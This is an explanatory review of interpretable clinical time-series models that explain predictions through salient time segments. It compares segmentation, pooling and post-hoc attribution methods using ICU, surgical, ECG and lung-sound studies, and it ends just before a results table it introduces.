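# Clinical prediction from salient time segments: models that explain themselves and explanations made after training

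## Clinical recordings, prediction tasks and two ways to explain a prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a medical event, such as death or organ failure, from the measurements a hospital has recorded about a patient. Most of these measurements form time series, in which each value has a time attached. Neural networks can learn to predict from such series, but a probability alone gives a doctor little to act on, so researchers have looked for ways to show which parts of a recording produced it. One approach divides the recording into segments, which are contiguous stretches of time that the model treats as single units. The model computes its prediction from a score for each segment, and these scores also serve as the explanation. The other approach trains any model and then applies a separate explanation method to it.

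Much of this work concerns intensive care, where the records are densest. According to *STREAM*, monitoring there still depends largely on alarms that sound when a single measurement crosses a threshold, and on severity scores that summarize a patient's whole physiology in one value a day.

### What a hospital records

An invented patient, a 67-year-old man, enters intensive care at 20:00 after a long abdominal operation. A bedside monitor stores his heart rate and mean arterial pressure every minute. The laboratory measures his lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, only a few times a day. It is 1.4 mmol/l at 20:15 and 1.8 mmol/l at 02:00. Nurses log each drug when they give it. By 04:00 the record holds 480 heart rates and two lactate values. Little happens until 03:00. Over the next hour his heart rate rises from 88 to 112 beats a minute and his pressure falls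 from 78 to 68 mmHg.

The fastest data in a record like his are continuous waveforms, typically sampled hundreds of times a second. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the electrical activity of the heart, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) that of the brain. Waveforms capture changes over seconds to minutes that intermittent measurements miss. In *Actionwave*, Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 20 prediction tasks on waveforms, including sepsis and low blood pressure during surgery. In sleep staging, another waveform task, a specialist or a model assigns each 30-second epoch of EEG to a stage of sleep, often based on much briefer events. According to *NeuroLingua* (2025), these events, such as the short bursts of rhythmic activity called sleep spindles, last 0.5 to 2 seconds.

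Vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation are charted regularly, from once a minute to once an hour. Laboratory results, drug doses and procedures are timestamped events, recorded at uneven times and at different rates for different variables (irregular sampling). Nearly all of them are recorded because somebody decided to test or treat the patient.

Models that predict death, organ failure and complications after surgery usually use both vital signs and events. *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2022) predicts delirium, pneumonia and acute kidney injury using data from 111,888 operations at one American hospital. The data include 56 variables recorded up to once a minute over the last 600 minutes of surgery. *Interpretable Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications*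 (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) predicts nine complications using data from 52,529 surgeries, including what the hospital knew about each patient before the operation.

Hospitals rarely share such data, and two public collections supply much of the evidence on intensive care. MIMIC comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 3.1 contains 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues shifted every patient's dates to protect privacy but kept the intervals between measurements. They did not clean the values, so implausible ones remain. HiRID comes from the Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes almost 34,000 admissions between 2008 and 2016,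 with most monitor values stored every two minutes.

The difference in resolution matters for any method that analyzes data over time. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, note that MIMIC-III, an older version still in wide use, holds vital signs at hourly resolution at best. A week of hourly data has 168 time steps, while a week in HiRID has 2,016 even after they thinned the data to one step every five minutes. Each collection also covers a single hospital, so good results on both still reflect the charting habits of only two institutions.

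### What the models predict, and how well

Yèche and colleagues worked with clinicians to define a set of prediction tasks for HiRID. For mortality, the model makes one prediction, 24 hours after admission. For circulatory failure, it estimates every five minutes the probability that a patient who is not in failure now will enter it within 12 hours. Failure means lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or the use of any vasoactive drug (one that supports the circulation by acting on the heart or blood vessels).

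Suppose the invented patient's pressure drops below 65 at 05:50, a nurse starts the vasoactive drug noradrenaline at 06:10, and the next lactate, at 08:00, is 3.1. By the definition, his failure begins at 08:00, nearly two hours after he started the drug, because until then the last known lactate was 1.8. The outcome the model learns to predict therefore depends partly on when somebody drew blood, and this may be why an explanation can seem to point at an odd moment.

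Reports on such models often give two measures of performance. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all the sensitivity levels at which the alarm could be set. Its chance level is the proportion of cases that have the outcome.

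The same predictions can look excellent by AUROC and mediocre by AUPRC. About 4% of the circulatory failure labels in HiRID are positive. In the benchmark, a recurrent network, which processes the series one step at a time, reached an AUROC of 0.907 and an AUPRC of 0.368 on this task. In the study by Li and colleagues, pneumonia followed 2.2% of operations, and the best model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.861 and an AUPRC of 0.151.

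McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the AUPRC is not generally the better measure when outcomes are rare, contrary to the claim in many papers. The AUROC counts all false alarms equally, while the AUPRC gives more weight to those among the highest scores and can favour improvements in patient groups where the outcome is common over improvements in groups where it is rare. The better choice depends on how the hospital will use the score. The top of the ranking matters most if there are only a few intensive care beds to give out, but errors at the bottom also matter if a missed case is far worse than a false alarm.

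### The same patient, explained in two ways

At 04:00 a model has eight hours of the patient's data, which divide into 16 half-hour segments. An encoder turns the raw measurements of each segment into a vector, a short list of numbers that summarises them. (Some models encode each time step instead.) Pooling then combines the 16 vectors, or 16 scores computed from them, into one prediction. The plainest form takes the average. Attention pooling takes a weighted sum

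h = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a₁₆h₁₆,

where hᵢ is the vector of segment i and aᵢ is its attention weight, a number that the network computes from the data and that sets how much the segment counts. The weights are usually positive and add up to one.

An attribution is a score for how much an input or segment raised or lowered the prediction. It has a sign, which an attention weight normally lacks.

Suppose a model scores each segment and adds the scores to a starting value of −3.0, which corresponds to a risk of 5% on the log-odds scale that logistic regression also uses. The scores of the 14 segments from 20:00 to 03:00 sum to roughly zero. The segment from 03:00 adds 1.2 and the one from 03:30 adds 0.9, which brings the total to −0.9, a risk of 29%. These two are the salient segments, meaning that the explanation marks them as having strongly influenced the prediction, and a bedside screen could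 shade them on the heart rate chart. Such a model is interpretable by design because its explanation consists of quantities used to compute the prediction.

That guarantee covers only the arithmetic from scores to risk, which is exact. An encoder produced the score of 1.2, and the sum doesn't show whether that score came from the heart rate or the pressure. Li and colleagues make this objection to several earlier models with built-in explanations. They argue that because the encoder transforms the data nonlinearly, the weights on its vectors need not reflect what the raw measurements contributed.

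The alternative starts with a black box, a model whose internal steps nobody can readily follow. It might also give a risk of 29% at 04:00, but without any segment scores. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes post-hoc explanation as extracting information from a trained model without changing it. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how fast the predicted risk would change if one input changed slightly, and treats a steep gradient as a sign that the input is important. Other methods alter parts of the recording and compare the predictions, or fit a simpler model that imitates the black box. Adding up the results within each half hour would produce the same kind of shaded chart as before.

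The attraction is freedom of choice, since the hospital can use whichever model predicts best. The cost is a second procedure whose output may or may not match what the first one computed. (Whether hospitals should use black boxes for such decisions at all is itself in dispute.)

Two shaded charts that look alike can therefore differ in how accurately they explain a prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose terms also apply here, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In a clinical setting, plausibility means how well the explanation agrees with what an expert would point to. Any intensive care doctor would point to the hour after 03:00. If the black box relied on something else, a chart that shades that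 hour is plausible but unfaithful. The paper describes this as possibly the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences.

Shickel and colleagues applied a gradient-based method to their surgical model and found that the frequency of oxygen saturation measurements was among the three most important inputs for seven of the nine complications. The saturation values were never in the top 20. Few surgeons would name the frequency of a measurement as a risk factor, but a network can use it, and an explanation that omitted this would be worse.

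One can check plausibility by asking clinicians. The usual check for faithfulness is a removal test, which deletes or replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If replacing the two shaded segments with quiet ones lowers the patient's predicted risk from 29% to 5%, while replacing two others leaves it near 29%, then the model used information in the shaded segments.

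### Why segments and not single measurements

Both approaches could score every minute separately, but a model that loses one minute's value can get nearly the same information from the minutes around it. The patient's heart rate, for example, was about 92 at both 03:10 and 03:11. A method that removes one minute at a time may therefore find that no minute matters, even though the whole climb in heart rate raised the risk sixfold.

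Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, contrast time series with text. Each new word in a text adds information, but the change from one time step to the next can be negligible, and the pattern shows up only over a stretch. This is even more true of waveforms, since one EEG sample out of the hundreds in a sleep spindle means nothing by itself. There are also too many steps to score separately. An operation in the data of Li and colleagues can hold 56 variables over 600 minutes, which gives 33,600 scores, more than anyone will read.

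Clinicians also seem to read charts in stretches of time. *Interpretation of continuously measured vital signs data of COVID-19 patients* reports that nurses and physicians searched for deviations, sometimes by threshold and sometimes by trend, but most often by both together, as with a breathing rate that rises over time and passes 30 a minute. They often dismissed very short deviations as measurement errors or the effect of movement, so an explanation that highlights one isolated minute would look like an artefact to them. Most of them had trouble with irregular deviations, because they could not tell how long or how severe a deviation had to be before it counted.

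It is less clear whether trends also predict better than current values. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) reviewed the question for hospital wards in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, which starts by acknowledging that the best way to interpret vital signs is still unclear. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* cites earlier work on intermittent measurements in which the slope, mean and spread of heart rate and breathing rate all predicted deterioration better than the latest value. In its own continuous data from COVID-19 patients, the mean remained useful but slope and spread were less informative, perhaps because dense recordings also capture the peaks and troughs of a patient's activity.

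Intensive care results are similarly mixed. For circulatory failure, Yèche and colleagues found that boosted decision trees given only the current values (AUPRC 0.389) beat every neural network given the whole history (best AUPRC 0.368). Shortening the history made no difference to the two networks on which they tried it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the outcome is defined by the current lactate and blood pressure. Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, later brought a network up to 0.391 by improving how the encoder handled each time step. For respiratory failure, however, summaries of the patient's history improved the trees, and shortening the history far enough hurt the networks. So for some tasks the case for segments rests mainly on redundancy and on how people read charts, while for others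 the segment carries predictive information of its own.

No choice of unit can recover information that the recording leaves out. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, a study of very sick ward patients, reports that eight bedside observations predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.707 for NEWS, a standard warning score built largely on vital signs. Altered mental status, laboured breathing and skin changes, none of which appear on a heart rate chart, were among the signs that the study found more sensitive than conventional vital signs.

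## Dividing a recording into segments

A method that scores segments must first set where each segment begins and ends. These boundaries limit what the explanation can show, because each score applies to a whole segment and a pattern that spans two segments gets no score of its own. The simplest methods cut the recording at equal intervals or slide a window along it. Others place boundaries where a model detects a change, learn which parts to select, or apply medical definitions.

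The invented patient's next two hours show how much the choice matters. His mean arterial pressure is steady at 72 mmHg from 05:00 until 05:46. It then falls by 2 mmHg a minute to 56 at 05:54 and stays there until after 06:00. Suppose a model scores each segment by how far the pressure drops between its first and last readings, and treats the segment as salient if the drop is 10 mmHg or more. Real models learn more complicated rules, but a simple one makes the effect of the boundaries easy to follow.

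### Fixed blocks and sliding windows

Fixed-block segmentation divides a series of length T into L blocks of C steps each, so T = L × C. Eight hours of minute-by-minute data (T = 480) with C = 30 give the 16 half-hour segments used earlier. If the recording has D variables, each block is a table of C rows and D columns. When C does not divide T evenly, the model pads the last block with zeros or drops the remainder. The surgical model of Li and colleagues uses blocks of this kind.

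Fixed-length blocks need no training and predict reasonably well. Peng and colleagues compared at least seven ways of turning raw waveforms into vectors for the same network, and fixed-length blocks were the only one to rank in the top three on all three datasets. When they represented each block by its frequency spectrum instead of the shape of its signal, the AUROC for low blood pressure during surgery fell from 0.695 to 0.578, but the AUROC for a mismatch between carbon dioxide in the blood and in exhaled air rose from 0.559 to 0.674.

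Dividing a recording into blocks can split an event. With ten-minute blocks, the boundary at 05:50 is in the middle of the patient's fall in pressure. The pressure falls by 6 mmHg from 05:40 to 05:49 and by 8 from 05:50 to 05:59. The other 2 mmHg of the fall occurs between 05:49 and 05:50, so it counts in neither block. The total fall is 16 mmHg, but no block reaches 10, so the chart stays unshaded. If the blocks had started five minutes later, one of them would have contained the entire fall. A rule based on average pressure would shade the block from 05:50, whose mean is 58, but leave out the four minutes in which the fall began.

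Overlapping windows avoid the dependence on the starting time. A window of length m that moves one step at a time produces T − m + 1 segments, or 471 ten-minute windows in eight hours. In the example, the windows that start at 05:45 and 05:46 contain the full drop of 16. Six neighbouring windows also show a drop of at least 10, and together the eight salient windows cover every reading from 05:42 to 05:58, about twice the length of the fall. Each minute belongs to as many as ten windows, which share most of their data and therefore get similar scores. Producing one score per minute requires a rule for combining these scores, and averaging them blurs the edges of the event. Larger steps between windows reduce the overlap but bring back some of the boundary problem.

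### Boundaries that a model places

Data-driven methods try to put segment boundaries where the signal changes. *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025) does this with EXCAP, which uses one network to divide the recording and another to predict from the segments.

The first network, the reference model, is a recurrent network with attention, trained beforehand. For each variable, it gives every time step an attention weight. EXCAP then replaces each weight with the highest one in its neighbourhood, which merges narrow spikes into broader plateaus. A change-point detector places a boundary wherever this smoothed curve jumps. If there are more segments than a set maximum, EXCAP removes the boundaries with the smallest jumps. It then pads the segments with zeros to a common length and marks as salient those whose average attention exceeds a threshold.

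The boundaries therefore depend on the reference model's attention, so errors in its attention can misplace them. If its attention rises at 05:46 and drops at 05:54, the segment matches the fall in the patient's pressure exactly. If the model responds only to pressures below 65, the segment starts late, at 05:50. If it relies on heart rate and hardly uses pressure, there may be no boundary near the fall, and the second network cannot correct this.

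The salient label has the same origin. The network that makes the prediction computes its own attention weights over the segments. Training links the two networks by pushing the predicting network's vectors for salient and background segments apart, but this doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends mainly on the segments marked as salient. EXCAP is therefore only partly interpretable by design, although Wang and colleagues present it as intrinsically interpretable.

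They tested it by setting the top-ranked 15% of each input to zero. On a set of ECG recordings, this lowered the AUPRC by 0.47. The drop was 0.15 for SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates contributions by including and leaving out inputs in many combinations, and 0.10 for a random choice. Some of this gap may arise because neighbouring values can make up for scattered missing points but not for an unbroken stretch.

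There is less evidence that the boundaries improve prediction. When Wang and colleagues removed both the step that trims the recording to salient intervals and a set of features describing slow trends, the AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.988 on the ECG data and fell from 0.992 to 0.983 on EEG recordings of seizures. The fall was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Hard boundaries can also jump when the data change slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that small changes in the input cause only proportionally small changes in the explanation, but their proof uses a smooth approximation of the change-point detector. When they added noise to the EEG data, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input was 4.5 for the weakest noise and 1.9 for the strongest. This pattern would be expected if even slight noise moved some of the boundaries.

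In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as circular, because defining a pattern requires knowing its boundaries, and placing boundaries requires knowing which patterns to expect. Their system, ConceptTime, trains a forecaster without labels and uses its prediction errors to locate the boundaries. It was competitive with the most accurate black-box models across 17 public benchmarks, and on an epilepsy benchmark it kept an accuracy of nearly 98% with 1% of the labels. After a steady 72 mmHg, the forecaster's errors would probably rise just after 05:46 and again when the fall stopped. But they would also rise when the arterial line was flushed, and that artefact would get its own segment. Boundaries can also be soft. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical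 Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) fit bell-shaped "islands" of time to trained models.

It is doubtful that these methods improve on equal-length segments, at least for post-hoc explanations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series before applying SHAP. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments did as well as the others or better. One reason was that the other methods often produced nearly the same segments. On one dataset, some methods produced segments of very uneven length, and weighting each segment's contribution by its length improved the explanations' scores. Without such a correction, a forty-minute segment can outrank a five-minute one only because it contains more data.

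### Learned selection

A network can also learn what to pick out of a recording without dividing all of it. Zhang, Gao and Ma (2023), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, built the Self-Explaining Selective Model (SESM) on this idea. It contains H parallel selectors, called heads. Each head reads the recording and outputs a list of zeros and ones, written sₕ for head h, with a one for every element it keeps. An encoder turns the kept elements of each head into a vector cₕ. A separate part of the network gives each vector a weight pₕ that cannot be negative, and the model classifies the recording from the sum

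p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_H c_H.

During training, a smooth random approximation stands in for the yes-or-no choices, because gradients cannot pass through a hard choice.

Zhang and colleagues found that training sometimes failed, with some heads keeping the entire sequence and others nothing. They added three penalties to keep the selections useful:

- The diversity penalty is max(0, 2 − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²), added up over all pairs of heads. For lists of zeros and ones, the squared distance is the number of positions at which two heads disagree, so the penalty vanishes once they differ in two places. This is a weak demand, and when Zhang and colleagues used more heads than necessary, some of them ended up agreeing with each other.
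- The stability penalty compares the vectors that one head produces for different recordings and grows as they become less similar. It encourages each head to pick out the same kind of pattern in every patient.
- The locality penalty is the share of the recording that each head keeps, added up over the heads.

Despite its name, the locality penalty limits only how much a head keeps. The penalty is the same for ten scattered elements as for ten adjacent ones, so a selection need not be a segment. For the patient's fall in pressure, a head could keep just the readings at 05:46 and 05:54, which are enough to calculate the drop of 16. The chart would then show two isolated points and leave out the decline between them. Zhang and colleagues regard the freedom to select scattered elements as an advantage because a single selection can join distant elements that belong together.

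The clinical test of SESM used ECG recordings of single heartbeats in five classes, about 83% of them normal. SESM reached an accuracy of 0.982, compared with 0.985 for an ordinary recurrent network. Three people without ECG training also classified beats, with an average accuracy of 0.543 without help, 0.610 with example patterns from an earlier model and 0.691 with those from SESM. Three people are too few to establish much, and a single heartbeat is much easier to search than a night-long recording from intensive care.

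### Intervals defined by medical knowledge

The segments described so far are unnamed, so someone has to look at the data to see what each contains. Expert rules can produce named segments, such as "rising creatinine" for a series of kidney tests. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) converts raw records into such intervals before any network processes them. Its knowledge base for diabetes has 159 definitions, which yield 506 named concepts. These describe states (such as high glucose), trends, treatments or the patient's circumstances. The network receives each interval as a start marker and an end marker, each with its time.

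To label trends, software fits a straight line at each measurement to the values in a preceding window of length w, then multiplies the slope by w to estimate the change. The label is "increasing" if the estimated rise is at least δ, "decreasing" if the estimated fall is at least δ, and "steady" otherwise. For glucose, δ is 40 mg/dl. Each label applies until the next measurement, unless the gap is too long, and the software merges adjacent intervals that have the same label.

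Because the rule uses a window of past readings, its label lags behind the event. With a ten-minute window and a δ of 10 mmHg, the rule labels the patient's pressure as decreasing from 05:51 to 06:00, but it actually falls from 05:46 to 05:54. A rule that defines low pressure as below 65 mmHg starts its interval at 05:50. A doctor could easily read both intervals, but neither starts at 05:46, when the pressure began to fall.

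Oded and Shahar evaluated the system on 57,078 admissions of diabetic patients from MIMIC-IV. It used the first 48 hours of each admission to predict six outcomes over the following 12 days, including death, kidney injury and severely high or low glucose. They trained two versions, one that makes all its predictions in a single pass and one that generates the patient's future intervals step by step. The table gives averages weighted by the number of patients with each outcome.

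| Model | AUPRC | AUROC | Average error in length of stay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERVenE, single pass | 0.672 | 0.901 | 44.4 |
| INTERVenE, step by step | 0.588 | 0.854 | 65.1 |
| Best network on raw measurements, by AUPRC | 0.627 | 0.895 | 48.5 |
| Single pass, statistical bins instead of medical rules | 0.676 | 0.901 | 47.6 |
| Single pass, every interval cut to one second | 0.593 | 0.864 | 51.8 |

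The last two rows help explain the first. Bins based only on each variable's standard deviation predicted the outcomes as well as the medical definitions did, except for length of stay, where the medical definitions were slightly better. The medical names therefore mainly add readability. Shortening every interval to one second removed the information about how long each state lasted and lowered the AUPRC by 0.079. The comparison with the network on raw measurements is harder to interpret because INTERVenE has about 20 times as many parameters, though a version a quarter of its size still reached 0.646.

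Rules are also sensitive to missing data. When Oded and Shahar deleted 10% of measurements at random, 94% of the labelled time stayed the same for states but only 86% for trends. Thresholds discard detail too, so glucose values of 260 and 300 mg/dl both become "severe hyperglycaemia". A variable without a rule produces no intervals, and each new disease requires a new knowledge base, which takes expert work to build.

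Nor do named segments make the model interpretable by design. The importance scores in INTERVenE come from a gradient-based method applied after training. Averaged over 300 patients, this method ranked severely low albumin, a known marker of mortality, as the strongest sign of death. Oded and Shahar note that the scores are not a complete account of any individual prediction. (Whether names like these are what clinicians need is a separate matter.)

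### How long a segment should be

Short segments can miss a trend even when the boundaries are in the right place. If the patient's recording is split into two-minute blocks, no block contains a drop of more than 2 mmHg. An hour-long block from 05:00 to 05:59 includes the whole fall, but a doctor who sees it shaded learns only that something happened within that hour. The block's average pressure is 69.5 mmHg, barely below the steady 72, so a model that uses averages might miss the fall.

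The right length therefore depends on the event, and most methods leave the choice to the developer. In *P2ExNet* (2020), which classifies series by comparing patches of them with learned examples, the user sets the patch size. Small patches produce basic shapes, and large ones produce combinations of shapes. A model could use several lengths at once, but its users would then have more scores to read.

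Segment length is different from history length, which is how much of the recording the model receives, though no segment can be longer than the history. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of history length by giving models 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes of waveforms that ended at the same moment, with the same patients and outcomes. For low blood pressure during surgery, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 for at least two minutes, the AUROC rose from 0.689 with five minutes of history to 0.729 with 30, with no further gain at 60 (0.727). The waveform from before the last five minutes therefore contains useful information about an approaching fall in pressure, and a method that receives only the final few minutes cannot highlight it.

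Results differed for other outcomes. For low oxygen saturation during surgery, the AUROC dropped from 0.635 with five minutes of history to 0.625 with an hour. In emergency patients, extending the history from 10 to 15 minutes improved predictions of persistently high lactate (0.502 to 0.577) but worsened the other three tasks. These figures are averages over whole groups of patients and do not show which part of a given recording mattered. They suggest that developers should choose the length of history and the range of segment lengths separately for each outcome.

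### What a segment's vector contains

Even a well-placed segment can mislead if its vector includes information from elsewhere. The receptive field of a value inside a network is the set of inputs that can affect it. In a stack of convolutions, which combine neighbouring time steps layer by layer, the receptive field has the length

R = 1 + (k − 1)(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where k is the number of inputs that each layer combines and dᵢ is the spacing between them in layer i. Four layers with k = 3 and spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give R = 31 time steps.

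Suppose such a network processes the patient's whole recording at 07:00 and only afterwards divides its output into ten-minute blocks. The vector for 05:50 to 05:59 then draws on readings from 05:35 to 06:14, 15 minutes beyond the block on each side. That includes the noradrenaline the nurse started at 06:10. A high score for the block might reflect the drug, but the shading on the chart would stop before 06:00. A recurrent network that runs in both directions, or one with attention between all time steps, can carry information from any part of the recording into any vector.

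Image recognition researchers have found the same problem in networks that explain a classification by pointing to parts of the picture. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* shows how large the problem can be.

In the networks this 2023 paper examined, the smallest average receptive field covered about 70% of the image, so a box drawn around one small part could mark a feature computed from most of the image.

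The obvious remedy is to divide the recording first and encode each piece separately. SESM does this, and each selection's vector contains only the elements that the head kept. However, the selections and their weights still depend on the whole sequence, so a selection can gain weight because of something outside it. EXCAP also encodes each segment separately at first, but it then mixes trend and frequency features of the entire recording into every segment's vector and runs a recurrent network across the segments in both directions, so each vector no longer depends on its own segment alone.

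Strict separation also has a drawback, because the encoder cannot interpret a reading in light of those outside its segment. A pressure of 56 means something different in a patient who was at 72 a few minutes earlier than in one who has been near 60 all night. An encoder restricted to the block from 05:55 to 06:04 produces the same vector for both if their readings inside the block are the same. Any difference in their predicted risk must then come from how the model combines the segments.

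## From segment scores to a prediction

How a model pools its segments also determines what information it provides about each one. Some pooling methods produce a signed score for every segment and each possible outcome, while others produce only a set of weights.

Training is harder than this arithmetic because the individual segments have no labels. The invented patient's record shows that his circulatory failure began at 08:00, but nobody marked which half hours contained signs of it. The model has to learn segment scores from one label for the whole recording.

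### One label for a whole recording

This kind of training is called multiple instance learning. The recording is called a bag, and its segments are called instances. In the original version, a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. This rule suits a brief arrhythmia, since a single episode makes the whole recording abnormal. A model can apply it by taking the highest segment score as its prediction. The collective assumption is looser and requires only that positive recordings contain a larger share of positive instances than negative recordings do.

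Shanmugam, Blalock and Guttag (2018), in *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification*, relied on the collective assumption to predict cardiovascular death in patients whose hearts had suddenly lost part of their blood supply. Each patient had an ECG lasting about two days and one label, died or survived. Most heartbeats look normal even in patients at high risk, so the method works in three steps:

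1. Software finds the peak of each heartbeat, cuts out the second around it and joins consecutive beats into an instance. It takes at most 1,000 instances per patient, or roughly 15 minutes of signal.
2. A small convolutional network gives each instance a probability of death. During training every instance inherits its patient's label, so normal beats from a patient who later died count as positive examples.
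3. The patient's risk is the average of the highest 20% of these probabilities.

Of the 4,975 patients, 107 died within 90 days and 217 within a year. The model's AUROC was 0.79 for death within 60 days, 0.81 within 90 days and 0.78 within a year. An older ECG measure, based on how much adjacent beats differ, had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.66 over the same periods. When Shanmugam and colleagues labelled the top quarter of test patients as high risk, that group of 312 included 19 of the 28 who died within 90 days. The great majority of the group survived.

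Performance fell when the network also learned the pooling step, with AUROCs of 0.54, 0.64 and 0.68. The 90-day task had only 77 deaths to train on, apparently too few to learn both how to score beats and how to combine the scores. Among the fixed rules, averaging the top 10%, 20% or 50% of scores gave similar results, as did taking the median. This is slight evidence against the idea that only a minority of beats indicate risk, because averaging over half the beats should then have diluted the signal. The network may instead have detected something present in most of a high-risk patient's beats.

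Shanmugam and colleagues evaluated only the predictions for patients, so it remains unclear whether a cardiologist would find the highest-scoring beats meaningful. They also removed ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker, before scoring, so the model's explanations could never point to one.

### Five ways to pool

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung et al., 2023) compares five forms of pooling. Its framework, MILLET, replaces the average pooling in an existing network with one of the other four. MILLET scores single time steps, but the same formulas work for segments. As before, hᵢ is the vector of segment i, aᵢ is its attention weight, and n is the number of segments. The classifier f turns a vector into one score per class, and Σ is the sum over all segments.

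| Pooling | Prediction | What it provides for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Average | f((1/n) Σ hᵢ) | No separate score |
| Attention | f((1/n) Σ aᵢhᵢ) | One weight, the same for every class |
| Instance | (1/n) Σ f(hᵢ) | A signed score for each class |
| Additive | (1/n) Σ f(aᵢhᵢ) | A signed score for each class |
| Conjunctive | (1/n) Σ aᵢf(hᵢ) | A signed score for each class |

Because the last three methods classify each segment before averaging, they produce signed evidence. A positive score supports a class and a negative one counts against it, so the same half hour can support "failure" and oppose "no failure". Conjunctive pooling is the new method, and it is called conjunctive because a segment needs both a high weight and strong evidence to matter.

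Suppose a conjunctive model estimates the patient's risk at 07:00 from the last four half-hour segments. Its attention weights add up to one, so it sums the products of the weights and segment scores without dividing by n.

| Half hour from | Events | Attention weight | Evidence for failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | Pressure steady at 72 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 05:30 | Pressure falls to 56 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
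| 06:00 | Noradrenaline starts, pressure recovers | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| 06:30 | Heart rate still high | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.41, and 0.40 of that comes from the half hour starting at 05:30. A chart of the attention weights would shade the half hour starting at 05:00, when nothing happened, and would not show that the half hour starting at 06:00 lowered the score.

Even if a segment's contribution is correct, subtracting it does not give the score the model would produce without that segment. Suppose someone deletes the quiet half hour from 05:00 and rescales the other three weights to add up to one, so that they become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The score rises from 0.41 to 0.875, although the deleted segment had contributed +0.06, because the fall in pressure now receives more of the attention. In MILLET, each weight lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own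 vector, so removing one vector leaves the other weights unchanged.

The five formulas are also closely related when the classifier is linear, as it is in MILLET. If f(h) = w·h + b, classifying the average gives the same result as averaging the classifications, so average and instance pooling make identical predictions from the same vectors. Attention and additive pooling make identical predictions for the same reason. Conjunctive pooling differs from those two only in multiplying the constant b by the average weight.

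A network with average pooling and a linear classifier therefore also has a signed score for every segment, w·hᵢ. Class activation mapping (CAM) reads these scores off the trained network. Early and colleagues count CAM as a post-hoc method, yet the average of its scores equals the prediction, apart from the constant. Conversely, a model built to explain itself can display scores that don't add up to its prediction. This happens in MILLET with additive pooling, because it multiplies each segment's score by its attention weight a second time before displaying it.

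### Lung sounds

*DeepBreath* (Heitmann, Glangetas and colleagues, 2023) diagnoses children from the sounds of their breathing, using a close relative of conjunctive pooling. The team used an electronic stethoscope to record 572 children at six hospitals in five countries, for about 28 seconds at each of eight places on the chest. The children had pneumonia, a wheezing disorder, bronchiolitis or no respiratory symptoms. Doctors gave each child one diagnosis and did not mark individual wheezes or crackles. Heitmann and colleagues see the lack of marks as an advantage, because people disagree about such sounds and a model trained on their marks would inherit the limits of human hearing.

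A convolutional network converts each recording into overlapping segments of about 1.3 seconds. For segment i it computes a probability of disease pᵢ and a raw weight vᵢ between −1 and 1. The attention weight gᵢ and the probability p for the whole recording are

gᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ) and p = Σ gᵢpᵢ.

All the terms in the second sum are positive, so the attention curve alone does not show whether a segment raises or lowers the prediction. A reader also has to check whether pᵢ is high or low. Because vᵢ is limited, the largest weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. In a 30-second recording, which has more than a hundred segments, no single segment can hold more than about 6% of the weight. This weighting is therefore better suited to a wheeze that returns with every breath than to a single crackle.

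A logistic regression then combines the probabilities from the eight chest sites into one probability for the child. Each segment therefore contributes exactly its site's coefficient times gᵢpᵢ to the log-odds of the diagnosis.

Heitmann and colleagues trained a separate model to distinguish each group from the other three, using data from children in Geneva and Porto Alegre. They tested the models on children from Senegal, Cameroon and Morocco. For comparison, they also fitted logistic regressions using only the child's age and breathing rate. The table gives the AUROCs.

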